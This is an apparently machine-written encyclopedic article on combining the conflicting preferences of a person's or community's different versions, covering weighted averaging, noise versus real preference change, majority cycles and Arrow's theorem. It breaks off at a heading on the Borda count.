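# Combining the conflicting preferences of one person's or one community's different versions

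## One agent with several preference orderings

A person's preferences vary with age, mood, role and the wording of the question, and a community's preferences vary across polls, votes and generations. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually starts from an agent with one settled set of preferences. An agent with several conflicting sets still has to make a single decision each time, so it needs a way to choose among the sets or combine them. Economists began studying this problem in the 1950s, and philosophers have since connected it to prudence, personal identity and voting theory.

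In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which of two jobs a woman called Aneri should take: a place on a police training programme or a post as conservation officer with her local council. Aneri values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little, so if her values stay as they are, conservation will suit her and policing will frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to take on the values of the places where they work. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and then the job will not frustrate her. Pettigrew adds that police work would fit those later values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones.

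Australia's October 2023 referendum is a national example. Voters decided whether to amend the constitution to establish an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice, a body to represent Indigenous people to Parliament. *Detailed analysis of the 2023 Voice to Parliament Referendum* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys of many of the same people throughout the year. Among 2,113 respondents who went on to vote, 58.9% said in January that they would vote yes. At the referendum, the yes side got 39.9%. The January survey and the October vote therefore give opposite answers about what Australians wanted in 2023.

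### The problem stated

A *version* of an agent is a person or community as it is at one time, in one context or on one possible future path. A version picked out by time is a *temporal self*. A context is the set of circumstances in which someone states a preference or acts on it, such as mood, role, wording or venue. How finely to divide an agent into versions is a separate, hard question. Once someone has made the division, the problem has a simple form: a set of versions, a set of options, a preference ordering or utility function for each version, and one decision to make.

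A *preference ordering* ranks the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Theorists usually require it to be complete, meaning that the version can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Preferences that run in a *cycle*, with A over B, B over C and C over A, are not transitive. They also leave the agent with no best option, since it prefers some other option to each of the three.

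An ordering does not show how much better one option is than another. A *utility function* adds this by giving each outcome a number that records how strongly the version prefers it. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so if u is a correct utility function for some version, αu + β is too, for any positive number α and any number β. Pettigrew illustrates this with the weather. If it is 20°C in Bristol and 10°C in Irkutsk, Bristol seems to be twice as hot, but in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50. It is therefore meaningless to say that one place is twice as hot as another, or that one outcome has twice as much utility. A change of scale preserves only the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them.

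Most choices have uncertain results, and the standard theory deals with these through *expected utility*. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability if she takes that option, and adds up the products:

V(a) = Σ P(s, if a) × U(a and s)

Here a is the option and s ranges over the possible states of the world. Suppose a learner driver is deciding whether to practise before a test. She assigns a utility of 8 to practising and passing, 0 to practising and failing, 10 to passing without practice and 2 to failing without practice. If practice raises her chance of passing from 50% to 80%, practising has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 and not practising has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she should practise. This calculation requires a single utility function U, but Aneri has at least two.

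An *aggregation rule* turns the orderings or utility functions of all the versions into a single ranking of the options. The best-known kind multiplies each version's utilities by a number, its *weight*, and adds the results. The table applies such a rule to Aneri. Its numbers are invented, as is the third offer, a clerk's job that neither self much likes.

| | Conservation officer | Police officer | Clerk |
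|---|---|---|---|
| Aneri's present self | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Her later self, if she joins the police | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Equal average | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal average, later self's numbers doubled | 10 | 10.5 | 5 |

Both selves put the clerk's job last, and it also ranks last on the average. This fits the *unanimity condition*, which economists also call the Pareto condition. It requires the aggregate to rank one option above another whenever every version prefers it. Nearly everyone accepts some form of this condition, at least as a starting point. It doesn't determine how to rank the two serious offers, because the selves disagree about them.

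With equal weights, conservation wins 7 to 6. If the weights add up to one, police work overtakes it when the present self's weight falls below three eighths. The last row of the table shows that doubling all of the later self's utilities also flips the recommendation to police work, even though that self's preferences and their relative strengths stay the same. Measuring a version's utilities in a unit half the size has the same effect as doubling its weight. So a weight has a definite meaning only on a *common scale*, a choice of zero and unit that makes the utilities of different versions comparable. Pettigrew already relies on such a scale in the story, where police work would fit Aneri's later values "very slightly better" than conservation fits her present ones.

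### Three kinds of answer, and a prior question

The simplest proposal is to average the versions' utilities with equal weights. Weighted aggregation lets some versions count for more, perhaps because they last longer, are closer in time or have thought harder about the matter. Pettigrew's own solution is of this type. Coherence-maximising rules select the consistent preferences that best fit the inconsistent set, or change it least, for instance by dropping the weakest preference in a cycle.

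People outside decision theory also suggest averaging. Jonathan Robinson, a political analyst, compared about 200 American ballot measures with survey estimates of opinion on the same subjects. In Nevada in 2016, the surveys implied that 86% of residents supported background checks on all gun sales, but a measure to require such checks got 50.4% of the vote. Asked which figure was the real one, Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that the answer was probably "some sort of smart averaging of the two." A plain average of the Nevada figures is 68.2%, but a more sophisticated one needs justified weights. Knowing why the two figures differ would help in choosing them. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, tested one explanation by rewording survey questions to stress a change from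 the status quo. They concluded that status quo bias probably accounts for some of the gap but not all of it, and that the effect does not always run in the expected direction.

Before anyone assigns weights, they must decide which preference sources to count. A *preference source* is any version, statement or choice that someone offers as evidence of what the agent wants, and its *standing* is its entitlement to count at all. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, but has since lost all interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She must decide whether her earlier self still has standing. Denying that self standing has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a weight of zero, but the reasons would differ. A low weight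 might reflect how long ago she held the ambition, whereas denying standing means treating an abandoned ambition as something that should not be counted, however recent or strong it was.

### Neighbouring problems

A conflict between versions resembles a disagreement between people, and much of the theory comes from the study of such disagreements. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) compares the conflict to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest decides how to divide the income of an estate, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each brother knows that he will soon lose control, and may try to restrict his successors' choices or give more to his favourites while he can. Two people who disagree can usually argue, bargain or go their separate ways, but Aneri cannot hear from the police officer she might become. The younger self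 always chooses first, and the older one has to live with the result. The choice can even determine whether the other party will exist. Aneri's later self in the table is a *choice-dependent self*, a future version that will exist only if she takes the police job, so giving that self a say over the conservation job already takes a side in the dispute.

In a community, people disagree both with each other and with their own earlier preferences. Biddle and colleagues estimate that between April and October 37.7% of Australian voters were steadily against the Voice and 36.0% were steadily for it, so these two groups nearly cancelled out. The reversal came from people who changed their minds, with 22.3% voting no after having intended at some stage to vote yes and 4.0% moving the other way.

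But people can change their answers without changing their preferences. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home, sees the clouds and goes back for it has learned something about the weather, but she wants what she wanted before. Expected utility theory represents this as a change in her probabilities, with her utilities unchanged. The Australian case is less clear. About four voters in ten would have liked more information about the referendum, so some of the movement may have been learning. Where it was, October's answer corrects January's rather than competing with it. Some answers that seem contradictory are also compatible. After the vote, 87.0% of Australians, including 76.0% of no voters, agreed that Indigenous Australians should have a "voice/say" on questions that concern them. One can believe that and still reject a particular constitutional body, which is how Biddle and colleagues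 interpret the result.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, concludes that full information does not guarantee that the preferences of a person's different selves will converge. Bykvist's example is a person who will wish to be single if he marries and will wish to be married if he stays single. If he wants marriage only on condition that he will still want it once he has it, learning about his future regret will end the conflict. But he may want it because he holds marriage sacred, and an ideal of that kind is not conditional on his continuing to hold it. Similarly, someone who wants to be honest in old age wants this even for a future in which he has stopped caring about honesty.

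Weakness of will is harder to separate from a conflict between orderings. In the simple case, a person has one settled ordering and fails to act on it. She judges throughout that she should not smoke, but smokes anyway. She needs help carrying out her decision, and has no second ordering to combine with the first. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* compares such a case with a different one. In the first, a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend may refuse him later because addiction clouds his judgement. In the second, a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century, who will inherit great estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke it. His judgement is not clouded, but his ideals have changed, and she may feel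 that she owes loyalty to two different men.

Many everyday cases fall between the smoker and the Russian. One is the man who resolves every month to start saving the next month. He may be weak, or he may be a series of selves over time, each of whom sincerely prefers that a later one do the saving. Strotz takes the latter view and finds "nothing patently irrational" in such a man, as long as he allows for the conflict when he plans.

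Aneri might object that her present utilities already include whatever concern she has for her later values, so nothing remains to combine. Pettigrew grants that this would be right on a constructivist reading of decision theory, on which an agent's preferences between options are basic and utilities merely represent them. He adopts the realist reading instead, on which utilities record what a person actually values and she works out her preferences from them. That seems closer to how people deliberate. Even someone who prefers the constructivist reading can ask how much concern for her later values Aneri *ought* to have, which is much the same question.

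### Origins

The idea that a person is less unified than he seems is far older than decision theory. Some interpreters find it in the Buddhist doctrine of no-self, and David Hume argued for something similar. It entered economics through two complaints about utility. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experiments and theory that utility functions cannot represent many people's preferences even approximately, because utility requires transitivity and those preferences lack it. On this account, a person's preferences can conflict at a single time. Strotz was concerned with conflict over time. He showed that people who discount the future at anything but a constant rate will make plans and later abandon them, even when every fact turns out as they expected. They can bind themselves in advance or choose only plans they will carry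 out. Strotz thought there was no clear answer to which self's wishes an outsider should respect, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

Parfit gave this thought a philosophical basis in 1973. He compared a person's survival with a nation's, which consists in stronger or weaker continuities of people and institutions. Just as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and later nations, a life may divide into successive selves that are more or less closely connected. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker raised the difficulty that we judge whether a man was prudent by his own concept of the good, but that concept changes as he does. A few years later the social theorist Jon Elster edited a collection in which philosophers, psychologists and economists asked whether the divided self was more than a metaphor.

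The recent debate starts with Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), from which Pettigrew adapted the title of his book. Bykvist holds that the value of a life for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would feel about it from some other life. Applied to Aneri's table, this would remove the present self's 3 for police work and the later self's 6 for conservation, leaving 9 for police work and 8 for conservation, so the police job comes out ahead. Her case doesn't quite fit Bykvist's later model, which assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout any one life, because Aneri would begin her police training with the values she has now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay for a general audience published by Open for Debate, Pettigrew treats the person as a collective whose current self holds power for a while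 and then steps down. That self must give some weight to the selves who come after her, but she is also a member of the collective, so her 3 stays in the sum.

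## What counts as a version, and when disagreement is only noise

Aneri's table has one row for her present self and one for the police officer she may become. But she might spend thirty years in the police, and there is no obvious reason why those years should share a single row. If each year gets its own row, the equal average for police work rises from 6 to 8.8 and the average for conservation falls from 7 to 6.1. The recommendation flips from conservation to police work, although only the number of versions has changed.

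### Ways to divide an agent

The most familiar way to divide a person into versions is by time. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, represent a person as a series of temporal selves, numbered from 1 to 100 in their example. Behavioural economists often use only two selves, a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer", or a "cold" state and a "hot" one. These two need not exist at different times, since the doer can want cake while the planner refuses it.

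A person can also have a different version for each role. *Multiplicity Self Narrative and Akrasia* (2014), an essay on acting against one's better judgement, describes someone who values career slightly more than family at work, and family slightly more than career at home. Wording can change a person's answer too, as in the surveys on ballot measures, but few people would say that a respondent has a separate self for each wording. Possible futures add the most versions. Pettigrew gives a person a utility function for every time in every possible course of events, so two possible jobs over thirty years give Aneri at least sixty yearly selves, of which she will become at most thirty.

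Probably not every passing state of mind is a version. Economists often model temptation as a brief change of preferences. Pettigrew thinks this leaves out the struggle, because a person whose preferences had simply changed would act on them without feeling any conflict. He gives the example of Bill, a lifelong atheist who is so frightened on his deathbed that he wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed. If so, Bill is like the smoker who begs for cigarettes, and the frightened Bill has no utility function of his own to include in the average. But a person with two sincere and opposed values also feels a struggle, so the feeling alone doesn't prove that she is tempted.

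### Are the selves real?

Some authors speak of several selves literally. In *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, Jamison and Wegener propose that people treat their future selves as separate people, and that choices over time are strategic interactions between them. They draw on neuroscientific studies in which imagining one's own future involves brain systems similar to those used for thinking about other people's minds. These studies are evidence about how people think about their own futures, but they don't show that the later person is someone else, because a brain could use one system for both.

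Other theorists use multiple selves as a modelling tool. *Rationality and time* (Heilmann 2010) uses them to extend decision theory and game theory. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021) surveys a large literature that treats a person's selves as players in a game. The player at each date picks the best action available, given what she expects the later players to do. A plan is an *intrapersonal equilibrium* if no player would gain by departing from it while the others keep to it. The simplest models have one player for each decision date. In continuous time, each player controls a short interval, which the theorist shrinks towards zero, so Strotz's "infinity of individuals" becomes a mathematical limit. Having so many selves does little harm here, because nobody adds up their votes, but the theory also provides no overall judgment for the whole person. He and Zhou doubt that one can even rank this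 kind of planning against naively making a new plan each day, because there is no common standard for comparing them.

Roelofs takes a middle position in *You are both one self and many selves*, holding that a person can have several conflicting personas within a single mind.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that before economists ask which of John's preferences has authority, they should know what makes him the same individual over time, which philosophers do not agree about. But people combine the preferences of distinct individuals whenever they hold an election, so averaging doesn't require the selves to be one person. Identity matters more for explaining why John owes his later selves anything, though it may settle less there than one would expect. *The Just Soul* (2014) argues that even if a person's day self and night self are separate units of moral concern, they are permitted to restrain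 each other far more often than two different people are, because they are physically, psychologically and narratively continuous. A criterion of identity also wouldn't determine how many selves John has between Monday and Friday, which we would need to know to give each self equal weight in an average.

### How the average depends on the division

Suppose a woman with two roles must choose between a promotion with longer hours (A) and a shorter working week (B). Her scores are on a common scale.

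| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 6 | 2 |
| At home | 1 | 6 |
| Equal average of the two contexts | 3.5 | 4 |
| Equal average with work split into two identical contexts | 4.33 | 3.33 |

With one version for each role, B wins by 4 to 3.5. Suppose she works in two offices and has the same preferences in both. If each office counts as a separate context, A wins by 4.33 to 3.33, even though her preferences haven't changed.

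Let w be the total weight on work. Then A scores 6w + (1 − w) and B scores 2w + 6(1 − w), so A wins whenever w is more than 5/9. With one office and one home, w is 1/2 and B wins. Adding the second office raises w to 2/3, and A wins. The result of majority voting among selves also depends on how the selves are divided. Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider a rule on which 51 earlier selves who prefer one option overrule 49 later selves who don't, and they object that it assumes equal weights. If each of the last 49 periods is cut in half, the later selves win by 98 to 51.

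A simple repair is to divide a version's weight among its parts whenever the version is divided. If the two offices get a quarter each, the averages return to 3.5 and 4. But this only preserves weights that someone has already chosen, and work and home got half each only because the first list had those two entries.

Time spent is the obvious basis for the weights, because cutting a week into smaller pieces doesn't make it longer. If the woman is awake for 112 hours a week and works for 40 of them, work gets a weight of 0.36 and B wins easily. A overtakes B once she works more than about 62 hours. This method assumes that every hour of holding a preference counts equally. Oddly, an employer who keeps her late every night can then tip the balance towards a job with longer hours, even though her preferences in each place haven't changed. The method also gives almost no weight to brief states,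 although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote, points out that what a doer does might be among the best experiences of someone's life.

Weighting by importance avoids both results. If the choice mainly affects her children, her role at home can count for more, however few hours she spends there. But someone has to judge what is important, and in *Multiplicity Self Narrative and Akrasia* that judgement also changes with the role. At work the person thinks career should come first, and at home the person thinks the opposite. Weighting by importance therefore assumes a standpoint outside both roles, perhaps a more reflective one, and whether reflection deserves that priority is a separate dispute.

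One could instead count distinct reasons. The second office adds nothing, because the woman prefers A there for the same reasons as in the first. This deals well with exact copies and explains why the split looked like a trick. But it assumes that reasons are easier to count than contexts. Suppose she wants the promotion for money and status, and the shorter week for time with her children. If money and status count as two reasons, work gets 2/3 of the weight and A wins again, but if they count as one, B wins.

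So none of these replies gives a neutral way to count versions, but they do make the weights explicit, so people can argue about them. With an equal average, whoever lists the versions sets the weights without having to defend them.

### Error, change and conflict

Adding entries to the list is harmless when they are repeated measurements of one preference. Suppose that a person's real score for an option is steady, and that each report of it contains a random error with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of n reports has an error variance of

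(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) / n² = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

Averaging is sound here, and more reports make the average more accurate. If a single report is typically wrong by 2 points, the average of four is typically wrong by 1 point, and the average of sixteen by half a point.

Averaging reduces noise this much only if the errors are independent. If each report's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n reports has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ² however many reports there are. If someone gave ten answers in one evening while tired, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would have 55% of the error variance of a single answer, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

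When versions really conflict, the mean may not match what any of them prefers. The woman who scores the promotion at 6 at work and 1 at home has a mean of 3.5, a score that neither version gives, and further reports will only make the estimate of that mean more precise. The mean may still be a fair compromise, but defending it as one requires an argument about fairness, whereas the formula above needs only statistics. The mean also goes out of date when a preference really changes. If someone's score climbs steadily from 2 to 8, the mean of 5 matches their preference only at the midpoint.

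It therefore makes sense to average first over the reports from each version, to find out what that version wants, and then over the versions, with whatever weights one can justify. Extra reports from the office then make the estimate of what the work version wants more accurate without giving that version more influence. But this requires knowing which disagreements are errors, and researchers seldom check. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large computational linguistics archive report whether the same annotator gave the same answers when asked again.

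Those who do check often have to interpret individual cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where the same person gave very different scores to identical chatbot answers. (RLHF trains chatbots on such human judgements.) One rater gave a reply that merely repeated the question a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and the paper attributes the 47 to careless reading. It classes 14 cases, or 31.8%, as preferences that the rater constructed while answering, and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. It attributes the rest to raters having no real attitude or to faulty measurement.

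A small difference between a person's earlier and later ratings is not always noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated a set of images again after six months, and most of the changes were to the next score up or down. The researchers looked at those images and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors of representation. This is their interpretation, and it is based on one annotator.

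### The kidney-allocation study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides much more systematic evidence. The researchers asked laypeople which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The researchers planned five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results cover only the 404.

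Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes swapped between sides of the screen, so that participants would not recognise them. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient.

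For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured *response stability*, the share of presentations in which a participant chose the patient she picked more often overall. Someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten presentations scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often where there were more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 0.62 over ten presentations, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. A 20% departure rate is therefore more than half the roughly 38% that pure guessing would produce.

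The other main measure, *model stability*, uses all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session, which predicts a participant's choices from the patients' features. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

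If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

The team then divided participants at the median of each measure. Both answers and models were stable for 147 people and unstable for 153. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had unstable answers but stable models. Both groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 kept using many features in much the same way. The 153 also used many, but the importance of each feature kept shifting. This last result needs some caution because the measure of shift adds up squared changes between sessions, so it can only rise over time, and errors in estimating the session models also increase it.

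People with unstable answers were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's answers and tested them on answers they had held back. With a network that scores each patient and picks the one with the higher score, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 doubly unstable people than for the 147 doubly stable ones. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the networks in every group. They also trained a network on one session at a time and tested it on later ones. For the doubly unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training. This trend was statistically significant when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second.

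These increases in prediction error are the study's best evidence that preferences really changed. Random error around a fixed preference would make a person's choices hard to predict, but the difficulty would be the same for tomorrow as for next week. The falling agreement between session models also suggests real change. Growing fatigue could also explain the errors, since tired people may answer more randomly in later sessions.

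Response stability is less informative because it ignores the order of the answers. A participant who picks patient A six times in the first three sessions and patient B four times in the last two scores 0.6, as does one who gives six As and four Bs in random order. The first has probably changed her mind, while the second probably has no firm view. Comparing the two answers within each session would help to tell them apart, since the first participant never contradicts herself on the same day. Keswani and colleagues collected those pairs, but their measure pools them with answers from different days.

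They also argue that the instability is not just random noise, because it rises with the difficulty of the comparison. That doesn't follow. They define a difficult comparison as one in which the participant's own weights give the two patients nearly equal scores. They estimate those weights with the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's lead in score. A lead of 3 makes the choice of A 95% likely, and a lead of 0.5 makes it 62% likely, so a person with fixed preferences and a constant amount of noise would also change her answer most often on the difficult comparisons.

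*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, helps to show how much of the apparent instability comes from the models. Its main experiment analysed 52 people over as many as ten sessions. The study also simulated decision-makers who always applied one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. For real people the figure was 79.6%. If real people's rules are about as easy to estimate as those of the simulated people, more than half of the disagreement between their sessions would have appeared even if they had been perfectly consistent. The later study's correction for chance does not remove this kind of error.

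Carelessness doesn't explain all of the remaining inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues made participants confirm each choice, and participants changed their answer less than 2% of the time. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in one case. Some of them may have been indifferent. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick either one on different days while following the same principle, though the choice still matters a great deal to the patients. Haste may explain more of the inconsistency in the later study, where the 153 doubly unstable people answered faster than the 55 whose models were stable.

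The records of choices don't include the participants' reasons, which Keswani and colleagues regard as a basic limit of learning preferences from choices. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they want, or they may have been working out what they thought, which would make their later answers better evidence. The researchers asked people to describe their strategy only once, at the end of the fifth session, so the descriptions can't show when or why a strategy changed. Asking for reasons in every session would help distinguish between these explanations.

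For the 55 people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable, pooling all the sessions is a reasonable way to estimate one set of priorities. For the 153, the pooled estimate may describe a view they didn't hold in any session.

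## Combining rankings: majority cycles, Arrow's theorem and the Borda count

When versions really disagree, a person may know only how each of them ranks the options, not how strongly each cares. For example, a man nearing retirement could stay in the city (A), move to the coast (B) or move to the town where his daughter lives (C). He writes down his ranking on nine occasions, and each occasion is a context with one vote.

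| Context | Occasions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working days | 4 | A | B | C |
| Holidays | 3 | B | C | A |
| After visits to his daughter | 2 | C | A | B |

He prefers A to B in six of the nine contexts, B to C in seven, and C to A in five. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though the ranking in each context is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this possibility in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it with three voters, one for each of the three different rankings.

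### What a cycle costs

Suppose the man compares two options and then compares the winner with the third. If he starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If he starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If he starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The option he leaves until last always wins, so someone selling houses on the coast could get him to choose the coast by having him compare the city and his daughter's town first.

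Control over the order of comparisons can also make cycles less likely. Rubinstein and Segal study a consumer who compares lotteries by random sampling, which can produce cycles. An outsider who wants a quick decision and chooses the order can keep the probability of a cycle to 1/16 or less when each lottery has two outcomes. If he sees the result of the first comparison before arranging the rest, he can rule cycles out.

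A cycle also exposes the man to a *money pump*, a series of trades in which he accepts each one but ends up where he started, only poorer. Suppose he owns a flat in the city and a dealer offers him three swaps in turn, each for a £100 fee that is too small to change any of his rankings. If he follows the majority of his contexts, he pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves him back in the city with £300 less.

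If he knows that all three offers are coming, he pays £100 for C and stops. He can see that once he has B he will swap it for A, so swapping C for B would leave him with A, and he prefers C to A. The full pump works only if he judges each swap without looking ahead. Pettigrew also denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. But even with foresight, the man's final choice depends on which swaps the dealer offers and in what order.

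May looked for cycles in individuals' choices. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions, with no ties allowed.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and none had the reverse cycle. The majority preferences of the whole group also formed a cycle, with X preferred to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5 and Z to X by 33 to 29. May explained the cycle by comparing the three qualities to three voters. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth, so anyone who picks the partner who is better in more respects will have cyclic preferences.

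The seventeen cycles are weaker evidence than they seem. If each student's three answers had been independent and the group totals the same, about 19 of the 62 students would have cycled in this direction (39/62 × 57/62 × 33/62 ≈ 0.31). Some students may also have had a consistent ranking each time but changed it between occasions. Each student answered each question only once, so the experiment cannot distinguish a lasting cycle from a change of mind.

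### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might avoid cycles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule which uses only rankings has some serious defect. For the versions of one person, his five conditions are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of consistent rankings that the versions might have.
- *Ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
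- *Unanimity*: if every version prefers one option to another, so does the aggregate.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no version whose preferences the aggregate always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the aggregate ranks two options depends only on how the versions rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Two versions are enough to show why. Suppose the present self prefers A to B, the later self prefers B to A, and the rule ranks A above B or ties them. By independence, it must do the same wherever the selves place C. Now suppose the present self ranks the options A, B, C and the later self ranks them B, C, A. Both prefer B to C, so by unanimity the aggregate ranks B above C, and by transitivity it must rank A above C. Only the present self prefers A to C, so by independence the present self's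 preference must prevail whenever the two disagree in this way about A and C. Repeating the argument with the options relabelled shows that the same holds for every pair, so the present self is a dictator. If the rule had instead ranked B above A, the same argument would have made the later self the dictator.

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Using utilities on a common scale would avoid his impossibility theorem, if someone could justify the scale.

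Arrow was concerned with societies, but other writers soon saw that his problem could arise inside one person. Steedman and Krause (1986) apply the theorem to an individual decision-taker in an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. A person who judges the same options from several points of view has to form a consistent overall ranking from them, and the theorem limits how he can do it. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenges the common assumption that individual choice is a much easier subject than collective choice. But the analogy with a society holds only if Arrow's conditions are reasonable demands on one person.

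### Do the conditions suit one person?

The ordering condition suits a person better than it suits a society. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow treated society as an agent with preferences of its own. Levi (1982) mentions the possible reply that groups are sometimes agents. The retiring man is one, and he has to choose where to live. He doesn't strictly need a full ranking, though. Arrow later defended the condition on the grounds that it stops the outcome from depending on the path taken to it. The economist Charles Plott found that this requires only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive. But relaxing the condition this far leaves only rules that give each member of some group of versions a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If all nine of the man's contexts had a veto, the rule would never rank any of his three options above another, because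 at least one context opposes each such ranking.

Unrestricted domain is more open to question. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that, in conflicts between moral values, each value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing values need not handle every imaginable combination of rankings. This argument works well for May's three qualities, since X is always more intelligent than Y. It is much weaker for temporal selves, who do change their minds and whose future rankings nobody knows in advance. Binder's *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019) also argues for keeping the condition, because the same procedure should work for people with different identities.

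Hurley's reply also has to deal with later theorems that use only the rankings people actually have. These theorems replace independence with the requirement that if the versions rank two pairs of options in the same pattern, the aggregate must rank both pairs the same way. This requirement is easier to reject than independence. If the man has promised to live near his daughter, the promise may matter to the choice between A and C but not to the choice between A and B, even if the versions rank both pairs in the same pattern.

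Suppose the man is deciding whether to save 5%, 10% or 20% of his income, and in every context he likes an amount less the further it is from his favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of contexts, majorities then cannot cycle and the median favourite wins. The method works for quantities such as temperature or spending, as long as all the versions judge the options along one common line. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, shows how easily this condition fails. An engineer compares four car designs by weight, cost, and power relative to weight. Each criterion is simple, since lighter is better, cheaper is better and a higher ratio is better. But the three rankings are a, b, c, d for weight, c, b, d, a for the ratio and d, a, b, c for cost, and majorities among them cycle over a, b and d.

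The ban on dictators has an obvious moral basis in politics, where a dictator overrules other people. The case against letting a person's present self dictate seems less obvious, because that self has to make the decision, but Pettigrew rejects this too. Such a rule would let Aneri depart from her current values only if doing so served them. He thinks the right answer must weigh how well conservation work suits her now against how well police work would suit her later, which is impossible if either self dictates. This assumes that the later self has some claim on the decision, which a defender of the present self would deny.

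But different versions take turns being "the present self". Always obeying the present self makes Monday's self the dictator on Monday and Tuesday's self the dictator on Tuesday. Each decision then follows one consistent ranking, but the series of decisions may not, just as Strotz's brothers undo each other's plans.

People object less to a dictator when it is a criterion rather than a person. Gaertner reports that the philosopher Marcel Weber would let fruitfulness decide between scientific theories. But the engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson say that letting one criterion decide is "not a rational solution" for choosing a design.

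Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the condition also forbids using preferences about other options that are still available. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would make any collective preference between Al Gore and George W. Bush independent of how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Pettigrew rejects independence for selves and uses the Borda count to explain why.

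### The Borda count

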